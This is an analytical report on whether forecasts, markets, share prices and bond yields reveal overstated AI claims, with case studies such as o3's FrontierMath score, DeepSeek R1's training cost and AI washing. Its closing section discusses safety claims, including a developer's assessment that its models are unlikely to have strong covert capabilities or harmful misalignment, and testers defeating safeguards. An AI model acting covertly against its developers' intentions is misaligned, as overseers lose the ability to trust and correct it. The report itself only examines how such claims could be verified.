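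Other forecasts also moved as if the claim were true. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, which suggests that forecasters did not seriously doubt that o3 had reached 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30% below the eventual result for forecasts made before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it for those made afterwards.

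When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10% of the problems (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). But the two tests differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation said that every released version used less computing power than the December version, which it had tested on a different benchmark. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch's highest figure for o3 later rose to about 18.7%, closing more than half of the gap with OpenAI's claimed 25%.

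The 25.2% figure overstated the performance of the model that customers received. None of these public forecasts put the claim below even odds before Epoch's result, so the case counts as wrong acceptance. The figure may have been accurate for the December system, and Epoch's test of a different model cannot settle that. There is also no good evidence that access to the problems inflates scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports no statistically significant differences between a later OpenAI model's results on problems whose solutions the company could see and its results on problems whose solutions it could not.

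A second market, Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?*, could not have exposed the exaggeration because it would settle on OpenAI's own figure even if Epoch published a different one. A trader who knew Epoch's result months in advance might have earned nothing from it.

Believing o3's inflated FrontierMath score helped some forecasters more than it hurt them. Just before the score was announced, traders on Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 20% chance that any model would reach 80% by the end of 2026. By July 2025, they gave it 57%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set in June 2026 and 88% on the hardest tier in Epoch's tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). Forecasters who dismissed o3's score and kept the old forecast would have badly underestimated the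 field's progress, even though they were right that the score was inflated.

The benchmark now has little left to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier. Epoch had also found flaws in the test, and in June 2026 it corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In September it launched a successor made up of 68 unsolved mathematical problems.

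### Speed, manipulation and coverage

Forecasting platforms usually react more slowly than markets. Polymarket's odds on Google rose twelvefold during the GPT-5 launch, and the trader who moved first made the most money. Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus forecasts to lag behind financial prices because the site is not a betting market. The median can also include old forecasts from users who were too busy to update them in the week of a launch. Surveys are slower still because they record opinion only when someone sends out a questionnaire.

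People have less incentive to manipulate a forecasting platform than a market, because a false forecast wins no bet. But it also loses no money, whereas someone who pushes a market price the wrong way risks losing money to better-informed traders. A median protects against a few extreme answers only if many people respond. Adding four coordinated low forecasts to the 1,499 on general AI would hardly change the median. Only 15 people had answered the FrontierMath question in February 2025, and adding four low forecasts there would lower the median from the eighth-lowest genuine forecast to the sixth-lowest, if all forecasts counted equally.

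Platforms' main advantage is that they can ask about claims too obscure to attract traders' money. Manifold's holdout question addressed OpenAI's figure more directly than any million-dollar contract on GPT-5 addressed OpenAI's claims about that model. Finding enough people to answer is harder, but AI models may help. On a standard test, the best models are now about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An organization could ask several models about every number in a launch post at little cost, but it would still need someone to run the tests that settle the questions.

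## Share prices around model releases

Far more money moves in shares than in betting contracts on AI, but Alphabet's share price reflects its search engine, YouTube and cloud business as well as its Gemini models. When a developer is private, any share-price reaction has to appear in its suppliers, customers, rivals or part-owners, and the direction depends on the claim. A better model is bad news for the developer's rivals. A model that cost very little to train may be bad news for chipmakers and good news for companies that buy AI services.

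### Google and Apple

Google and Apple have both made overstated claims about AI, and the dates of the claims and their exposure are known.

| Claim | First reaction | How the problem became public | Reaction to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advert for its Bard chatbot, 6 February 2023 | +4.6% on 7 February | Astronomers spotted a factual error, and Reuters reported it on 8 February | −7.7% on 8 February |
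| Google's video of its Gemini model, 6 December 2023 | +5.3% on 7 December | A Bloomberg columnist reported on 7 December how Google had made it | −1.4% on 8 December |
| Apple's preview of a more capable Siri, 10 June 2024 | +7.3% on 11 June | Apple announced a delay on 7 March 2025 | +1.6% that day, −4.8% on the next trading day |

In Google's advert for its chatbot Bard, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Anyone could have checked the answer, but Alphabet's shares rose until the press reported the mistake. They then fell, costing shareholders about $100 billion, far more than an error about a telescope could justify. Investors were already worried that Microsoft, which had presented its own chatbot on 7 February, would take business from Google's search engine, and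 a Google presentation in Paris on the day of the fall disappointed many viewers.

Microsoft's demonstration contained errors too. On 13 February the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that its chatbot had misreported figures from the clothing company Gap's accounts, but Microsoft's shares barely moved. Both cases count as wrong acceptance. The difference between the two reactions suggests that investors cared much more about who would win the search business than about whether either chatbot was accurate.

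The Gemini video appeared to show the model chatting with a person in real time about drawings and objects, but Google had used still images and typed prompts. Its launch material also compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on the exam benchmark MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, although the scores came from different testing methods. Google's technical report showed that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the method used for GPT-4's figure, while GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the method used for Gemini's. An investor who read the report could have discounted the comparison on launch day.

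When Alphabet's shares rose the day after the Gemini launch, investors were wrongly accepting the video and the comparison, though some of the rise may have been deserved because Gemini was a real and competitive model. The 1.4% fall that followed was no larger than many ordinary daily movements.

Investors also wrongly accepted Apple's claim about the new Siri. They believed it for longer than they believed the other companies' claims, and Apple itself, not a sceptical investor, ended that belief. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that engineering problems might delay the new Siri, and the shares did not fall then either. They fell 4.8% on 10 March, but the S&P 500 lost 2.7% that day, so only about two percentage points of the fall were specific to Apple. A shareholder lawsuit alleges that Apple had no working prototype of the features it advertised. Darrow, a company that looks for potential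 lawsuits, notes that Apple lost nearly a quarter of its value, about $900 billion, between its peak and the aftermath of its June 2025 conference. But that period includes the worldwide fall in share prices after President Trump announced new tariffs in April, which hit Apple especially hard because it makes most of its phones in Asia.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the training cost of V3, the base model for R1, in a technical report on 27 December 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, when American exchanges were closed for a public holiday. The cost figure had been public for four weeks when chip shares fell sharply. Between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost 17.0% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, and the SOX index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for outside analyses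 of R1 and data on its popularity to circulate.

DeepSeek calculated its cost figure of $5.576 million by multiplying a reported 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. A later peer-reviewed paper put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning, the stage that turned the base model into a reasoning model, at about $294,000. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Those estimates also cover only computing, and they are 13 to 33 times the sum of DeepSeek's two figures.

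Investors could test parts of DeepSeek's account. Anyone could download R1 and run benchmarks on it, and the results were close to those of OpenAI's o1. R1's price was also public, at $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for o1-preview. Other companies could host the model themselves, so DeepSeek could not have kept up that price difference merely by selling at a loss.

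The training cost was harder to check, but an outsider could at least ask whether the chip hours were plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of training text:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The training computation, spread over 2.788 million chip hours, comes to about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, or a third of the H800's rated speed at standard precision. That is a normal rate, so the figure was believable for a single successful training run. The calculation cannot show how many failed runs came before it.

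The later doubts were mostly about those other costs. On 31 January the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. That estimate contradicts the popular version of the claim, that a small company had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million, but not DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million, which covers fewer costs. Nvidia's share price had already fallen as if the popular version were true, so the episode counts as a wrong acceptance of that version. DeepSeek's own figure gets no score because no outsider has audited it.

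Investors could sell Nvidia shares without believing DeepSeek's exact figure, because even ten times that figure would have been less than the estimate for GPT-4. Their assumption that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips was weaker. In the three months to late April, Nvidia took in $44 billion in 2025 and $82 billion in 2026. Weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use.

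Selling may have been reasonable even though demand grew. A rise of 34 percentage points in investors' estimate of the chance that Nvidia was worth only half its previous price would produce a 17% fall, and they may have been right to take that risk more seriously even if it came to nothing. Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day, so evidently many investors thought the first reaction was too strong. The episode shows that a huge price change can follow a cost claim that nobody has audited, and can come weeks after the claim was published.

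### Kimi K3 and its rivals

The main American share indices fell by almost identical amounts around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the heaviest losses were elsewhere. The table gives Taboga's figures, measured from the first day's close to the last day's close.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
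| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO future) | no figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-IPO future) | no figure | −1.8% |

Moonshot did not claim to have trained K3 unusually cheaply, and it charged prices close to those of the leading American developers, so chipmakers had less to fear than in January 2025. K3 was a bigger threat to Zhipu and MiniMax because it was a stronger competitor for the same customers. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring model that anyone could download, about five points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. MiniMax's M3 had been the only downloadable model that could take images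 and video directly as input.

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good downloadable models, and their shares hardly suffered, though their investors had read the same claims by Moonshot as Zhipu's investors. The gap between Zhipu's 35.1% loss and Xiaomi's 3.9% gain therefore reflects how much each company depended on selling models, and is little evidence of how firmly investors believed Moonshot's benchmark scores. Independent tests broadly supported the scores, so the reaction still counts as a weak case of correct acceptance.

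The January period also fell in an earnings season, so Taboga's caution about unrelated news applies to both releases. Such news could have reduced the losses as easily as added to them, so the effect of K3 could have been larger than the losses. General market news is unlikely to be the main reason for Zhipu's fall. A global index of technology shares fell 4.4%, and if Zhipu normally moved twice as much as that index, this would account for about nine points of its 35-point fall. News about Zhipu itself is harder to rule out.

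The returns on the OpenAI and Anthropic futures are the least reliable figures in the table. A future on a listed share stays close to the share's price because traders can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Before Anthropic's listing in November, outsiders could not freely buy shares in either company, so little kept the futures' prices close to what the companies were worth. Taboga warns that the futures' returns are not directly comparable with those of ordinary shares. They are too unreliable to show that K3 hurt OpenAI almost three times as much as Anthropic, and neither future can be scored as a separate judgement of Moonshot's claims.

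### Sixty-five releases taken together

A single launch can coincide with a war or a round of earnings reports, which also move share prices. Averaging over many launches reduces the effect of such events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers releases between March 2024 and March 2026, including 29 by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers.

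They used OpenRouter's records to build a weekly index of growth in AI use, measured by tokens, spending and users. They then estimated how each American share had moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the general market. Each week they sorted the shares into five groups of about 680, from those that moved most strongly with AI use at the top to those that moved least strongly or in the opposite direction at the bottom. The table shows how much better the top group did than the bottom group around releases. The figure in brackets is the t-value, a test statistic like θ with the same threshold of 1.96.

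| Trading days around the release | 29 releases by the five leading developers | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| One day before to one day after | 1.13% (2.59) | 0.46% (1.49) |
| Release day to one day after | 0.70% (1.95) | 0.38% (1.58) |
| Release day to five days after | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| The same, adjusted for six common patterns in share returns | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

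Investors seem to treat a release by a leading developer as good news for companies that benefit from AI, although the adjusted result is significant only at the 10% level. Measured from five days before the release, these companies' lead over the comparison group grows to about 3.5%, and roughly half of it arises before the model is out. Leaks could explain that, or developers may tend to release models when investors are already enthusiastic. Much of the revaluation is unrelated to releases. Over the whole period, the companies that benefit from AI beat the comparison group by 0.60% a week, and the difference was still 0.34% a week when Borri and colleagues removed the weeks with releases by leading developers.

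Most of the companies in the two groups do not develop AI models. Among the S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps sell advertising, had the strongest positive link to AI use, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the strongest negative one. Their shares might react when a useful new model is released, but would hardly react if its reported benchmark score were two points too high.

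Researchers could in principle compare reactions to the releases that involved overstated claims, such as Llama 4 and o3, with reactions to the rest of the 29, but they would be likely to detect only a large difference. The t-value of 3.31 implies that the five-day reaction has a standard deviation of about 2.8% across releases. If five releases involved overstated claims, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.9 percentage points between the two groups' average reactions, which is more than twice the average reaction to all 29.

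Meta's own share price after Llama 4 would not help either, because Meta released the model on Saturday 5 April 2025, just after new American tariffs had set off a worldwide fall in share prices.

### Companies that exaggerate their use of AI

Companies that don't develop AI models also exaggerate. Regulators and lawyers call it AI washing when such a company overstates how much it invests in AI or what its AI can do. These cases outnumber model launches, and researchers can compare what a company said with who it later hired.

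Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 American companies outside the technology sector said about AI with how many AI specialists they employed from 2016 to 2024. Li measured talk by how much managers said about their own AI projects in the prepared part of calls with investors, using a language model to discard vague mentions and outsourced work. Online résumés provided the share of employees with AI-related jobs. Companies that talked more about AI did employ more AI specialists, mainly because large and well-funded companies do more of both. But when a company increased its talk, it did not go on to hire more specialists. Hiring, unlike talk, predicted later AI patents.

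According to a later summary of Li's *AI Washing*, a rise of one standard deviation in talk about AI raised a company's share price by about 0.2% over the three days around the call, while actual hiring had no immediate effect. Over the following year, the gain from talk became a 1.9% loss, while a similar rise in hiring led to a 9.3% gain. The initial gain from talk was about seven times as large when the company was about to sell new shares, which is when managers profit most from a high price.

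The two versions of the study differ on long-run returns. In the 2025 version, talk about AI was still associated with higher returns a year later, and only companies that talked but employed no AI staff over the next four quarters did worse. The short-run result is the same in both versions, and it means investors wrongly accepted the talk in cases where nothing followed it.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern among about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China. They scored exaggeration partly by having an AI model examine companies' investor presentations. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with an extra return of about 1.3% in the days around an earnings announcement. Companies with little real investment in AI gained no less than the others, so investors did not distinguish between them at first. Over 180 days,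 however, the same rise in exaggeration was associated with a return about 7.4 percentage points lower for those with little real investment. *Speculation in the Age of AI* found that overvaluation lasted three quarters and reversed over the next seven.

Some of the later share losses attributed to AI washing may reflect bad business rather than investors discovering an exaggeration. Li and Wen and Guo both identify the empty talkers partly by what the companies did in the year after they spoke. A company that runs into trouble will often stop hiring AI specialists, which can get it counted as an empty talker, and its shares will fall as well.

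Some investors detected the overstatement early, but they did not put enough money behind their doubts to keep the price down. In Li's data, companies that talked more about AI attracted AI-focused investment funds, but this effect vanished for companies that then employed no AI staff. Wen and Guo found that long-term institutions, which often visit companies in person, cut their holdings in companies that exaggerated, while short-term institutions bought more.

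The first reaction can be large for individual companies. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing' became*, gives the example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose 600%, and which resembles the companies that added ".com" to their names in the 1990s. In early 2024 a short seller accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business, and the shares fell 30%, according to Fortune (2026). The shareholders who sued Innodata allege that it had misled them since May 2019. If they are right, the share price reflected a false claim for almost five years, until a short seller with a financial interest in exposing it published the evidence, as had happened at Nikola.

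Claims that name another company can be contradicted much faster. In January 2026 Richtech Robotics announced a partnership with Microsoft, and two days later an article reported that Microsoft denied it, according to CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026).

CRA, a consultancy that works on shareholder lawsuits, counted 87 AI-related class actions in the United States from 2021 to March 2026, of which 37 alleged AI washing. The median company lost 58% of its peak market value during the period covered by the complaint, though CRA warns that market and industry news contributed to these losses. Shareholders rarely sue unless the share price has fallen, so the lawsuits mostly leave out exaggerations that investors missed or ignored, and cannot show how often share prices fall in response to false claims.

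Regulatory enforcement offers even less evidence so far. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, imposed its first penalties for AI washing in March 2024 (Melchiondo 2024, *SEC Issues First AI-Related Civil Penalties and Warns Against “AI Washing”*). Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, but neither had listed shares, so there was no share price reaction to measure.

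### Software and security shares in 2026

In early 2026 investors began selling shares in companies whose products AI might replace. On 3 February, after Anthropic added tools for legal work to its Claude Cowork assistant, shares in the legal information company Thomson Reuters fell about 16%. On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which searches software for weaknesses that hackers could use. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each fell about 8% that day, although few outsiders could have tested the tool because Anthropic had given access to only a limited group of customers.

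Software shares fell again on 23 February. The consultancy Keystone reports that they recovered a substantial part of the loss the next day, and attributes the movements to fears about future competition rather than to any change in the companies' current business.

Investors did distinguish between companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an exploratory event study in which share prices fell most around 24 February at companies that earn money from modernizing old software, the work that AI agents seemed most likely to take over. The evidence from trading volume is less clear. Volume roughly doubled both for those companies and for the comparison group, so much of the extra trading probably had little to do with Anthropic's products.

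A partial recovery after one day does not show whether the falls were justified. Software customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so a company that is losing customers to AI may not report lower revenue until long after its shares have fallen. This report does not score the price changes as checks on Anthropic's claims. A security company's shares could fall because investors believe Claude Code Security works as well as Anthropic says, or because they expect a later version to be good enough even if this one is not.

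## Bond yields around model releases

Developers' most ambitious claims are about the whole economy, and no company's share price can test them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they aim to build AI that performs at or above human level on every task. Investors who expected this soon would have reason to change how much they save, which would move government bond prices even though these bonds have no direct connection to AI.

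Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that transformative AI would raise real interest rates (rates after allowing for inflation) whether it went well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect either to be much richer in ten years or to die before then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

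Economists call the simplest version of this argument the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + growth ÷ σ

Here ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, including the risk that they will not live to see it. Growth means growth in consumption, and σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add about five percentage points to ρ and therefore to the interest rate.

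The rule has exceptions. Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more in case of a bad outcome. Growth would leave rates unchanged if people cared only about consuming more than their neighbours, or if new products kept extra spending as valuable as before.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in at least 20 years, but far below what the rule implies if investors confidently expect 30% growth. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% or the current 2% to 3%. In an earlier online essay, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it,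 but the level of rates cannot show which is true.

### Yields fell when the theory predicted a rise

Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields changed around model releases for ordinary US Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS). Payments on TIPS rise with consumer prices, so their yields approximate real interest rates. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

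Instead, yields fell on average across the 30 release dates by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The average fall exceeded 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after a release. Andrews had thought any effect would probably reflect rising growth expectations, and called the result "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

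Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks could explain the early start, but so could unrelated news in the same weeks.

Many of the windows around releases overlap, so Andrews and Farboodi estimated the average path with the regression introduced earlier. For example, with windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, 6 August 2025 is in the windows of both Claude Opus 4.1, released the day before, and GPT-5, released the day after. The regression models the change in yields on 6 August as the typical effect one day after a release, plus the typical effect one day before a release, plus noise. Adding up the estimated daily effects gives the total change over the window.

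### Testing whether the falls were chance

Standard margins of error can be unreliable with so few releases, so Andrews and Farboodi ran a permutation test. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number of releases in each calendar year the same, and reran the regression. They repeated this 5,000 times. If very few sets of random dates produce a fall as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

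The permutation test assumes that releases are timed randomly within a year. That would be wrong if, for example, one developer's launch prompts a competitor to hurry. A time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the whole history of yields up to 199 trading days forwards or backwards. It assumes instead that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release it includes, so it could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

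Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 combinations of bond type and maturity. If the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level by luck. They therefore calculated corrected p-values by comparing the largest movement among the 12 with the largest in each artificial sample. The table gives these p-values for windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release.

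| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Metaculus date for general AI moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only the permutation test with the shorter window gives a p-value below 0.05, and that value is not corrected for having tried two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value from each test corrects for this, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence for an average effect of all releases is therefore suggestive but not strong.

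The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases around which Metaculus users' median forecast for general AI moved earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, but a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. The split also ignores how far the forecast moved, so Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields. With the shorter window, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value for all the bonds was 0.003. With the longer window, the correlation fell to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rose to 0.441. Longer windows contain more noise, but the finding depends on the choice of window.

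It is also odd that yields did not rise when the forecast moved later. One possible reason is that even those 13 releases raised Metaculus users' probability of human-level AI before 2040, by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95% by late 2023.

No single release explains the falls. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but leaving out that date makes little difference. If Andrews and Farboodi leave out two or three releases, the falls remain but can lose statistical significance. The falls also remain after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. Among the 17 releases, yields fell around those in 2025 as well as those in earlier years. An earlier version of the study, which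 concentrated on releases from 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields.

### A shorter window

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, object that multi-week windows pick up too much unrelated economic news. They used three-day windows around 26 release dates up to September 2025. They also moved Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025, the date in Andrews and Farboodi's list, to 11 December 2024, the release date in Google's own records.

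The ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day inside these windows and rose by 0.24 a day outside them. The fall is significant only at the 10% level. Christensen and Rudebusch also estimated the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Across four models, the estimated rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around the AI releases, though overall it rose by about a percentage point or more from its low in 2020 or 2021. The ten-year yield fell by a total of about 99 basis points inside the windows, so much of that fall probably came from something other than the natural rate, such as lower expected inflation or a smaller reward for the risk of holding long bonds.

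The short windows make unrelated news a less likely explanation, but yields also fell around meetings of the US Federal Reserve, by 6 to 39 basis points in the same four models. To check for this kind of coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew their imaginary release dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and economic announcements. The falls around the 17 good-news releases were still unusually large at long maturities.

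### Open and closed models

Whether bond yields rise or fall around a model release seems to depend on whether the model is open or closed. Björkegren studied 47 models released from late 2022 to August 2025. Of these, 23 were open, meaning people could download and modify them, and 24 were closed. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. Across all 47, the change was close to zero.

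The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the difference between open and closed releases. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. He found no meaningful differences by the model's Arena score, by its distance from the best model of the time, or, among open models, by whether the developer was Chinese.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. This does not necessarily contradict Andrews and Farboodi, because his comparison combined open and closed models. If good news about closed models lowers yields and good news about open models raises them, the two effects would cancel out. When he separated the two kinds, yields fell more around closed releases that moved the date earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi would expect, but the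 estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so a general belief that AI is advancing faster cannot easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Investors may care more about who will profit from a model, or how many companies will borrow money to use it, than about how capable it is.

### What a fall in yields could mean

Under the Ramsey rule, a fall in yields could mean that investors expect slower growth, that they see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters), or some of both. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the perceived annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because they set σ at 0.5.

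Added up over 30 releases, these small changes would mean that expected growth had fallen by 1.47 points, more than the 1% growth rate in Chow and colleagues' example of a normal economy. The annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Unless news between releases pushed beliefs back up, investors in 2022 would have to have put that chance at 2.93% or more, equivalent to at least about 26% over a decade. Both possibilities are hard to believe.

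Comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS also counts against extreme outcomes as the only explanation. If humanity went extinct, an ordinary bond and a TIPS bond maturing on the same day would both be worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone would have moved their prices by the same proportion. Long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation. Greater uncertainty about growth does not seem to explain the fall in yields. In the model, it would lower yields more at longer horizons, and Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern.

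Other economists think yields could fall because investors expect AI to succeed. In a model by Caleb Maresca, the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while many others worry about their wages and want safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the model's result that annual growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates instead rise substantially because households expect their wealth when transformative AI arrives to determine how much automated labour they control.

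Demand for safe assets could also rise without anyone becoming poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others. If an AI boom makes them richer, they may put part of the gain into government bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. Ricardo Caballero developed a model of this kind in 2026.

In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that AI could make government debt safer, because faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and could lower yields by about 70 basis points. By that estimate, the nine-basis-point fall they report surrounding 17 model releases would mean that investors had raised their growth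 forecasts by about 0.013 percentage points. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a similar fall in yields instead implies lower expected growth.

Default insurance prices give this explanation little support. If American government bonds had become safer, insuring them against default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price around releases. However, Kung and his co-authors also expect part of the fall in yields to come from lower inflation, which the price of default insurance does not reflect.

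AI could also push yields up by making companies borrow more to build data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) fitted a model to AI spending and found that the risk-free rate should rise by about half a percentage point. The falls in yields around releases do not rule this out, because companies usually announce and finance data centres at other times.

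### Why yields cannot check a developer's claim

Bond prices can help show whether investors take transformative AI seriously. The studies give some evidence that they do, since news about chatbots would otherwise be unlikely to move the price of 30-year government debt. The evidence doesn't show whether those investors are optimistic or pessimistic, much less whether a particular developer told the truth.

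One problem is that bond yields are noisy. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that changes in the ten-year yield have a standard deviation of about 6.4 basis points over a day, or 35 over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. A fall of 10 basis points around a single release would be unremarkable, and a benchmark score that was a few points too high would have a far smaller effect, if any.

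Even without noise, bond yields could not show whether investors disbelieved a claim, because economists have not agreed which way yields should move if they did. Suppose a developer exaggerates and bond traders notice. If the traders think real AI progress lowers yields, yields should rise, or fall less than usual. If they follow the Ramsey rule, yields should fall. Early detection requires a price to move against the claim, so without agreement on that direction, bond yields cannot be used to score any of the releases in these studies.

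## Do prices say anything about safety claims?

No public leaderboard settles whether a model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is "low". A year without a disaster would not prove either statement, and a single accident might not disprove them.

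A bet needs something more definite. The table gives the most practical options for three common kinds of safety claim.

| Official claim | Event that could settle a bet | Likely wait | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below a risk threshold | An outside reviewer publishes a verdict | Two to three months | The developer may change the threshold |
| The safeguards work | A tester defeats them, or an incident becomes public | Days or weeks for a test, months or years for an incident | Incidents can stay hidden |
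| The company will keep a commitment | The company meets or misses a deadline | Weeks or months | The company may revise the promise, or outsiders may be unable to check it |

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer promises extra precautions. The evaluation group METR took roughly two to three months to review Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026. The August report updated Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a contract that referred only to "Anthropic's threshold" could have changed meaning while people were trading it.

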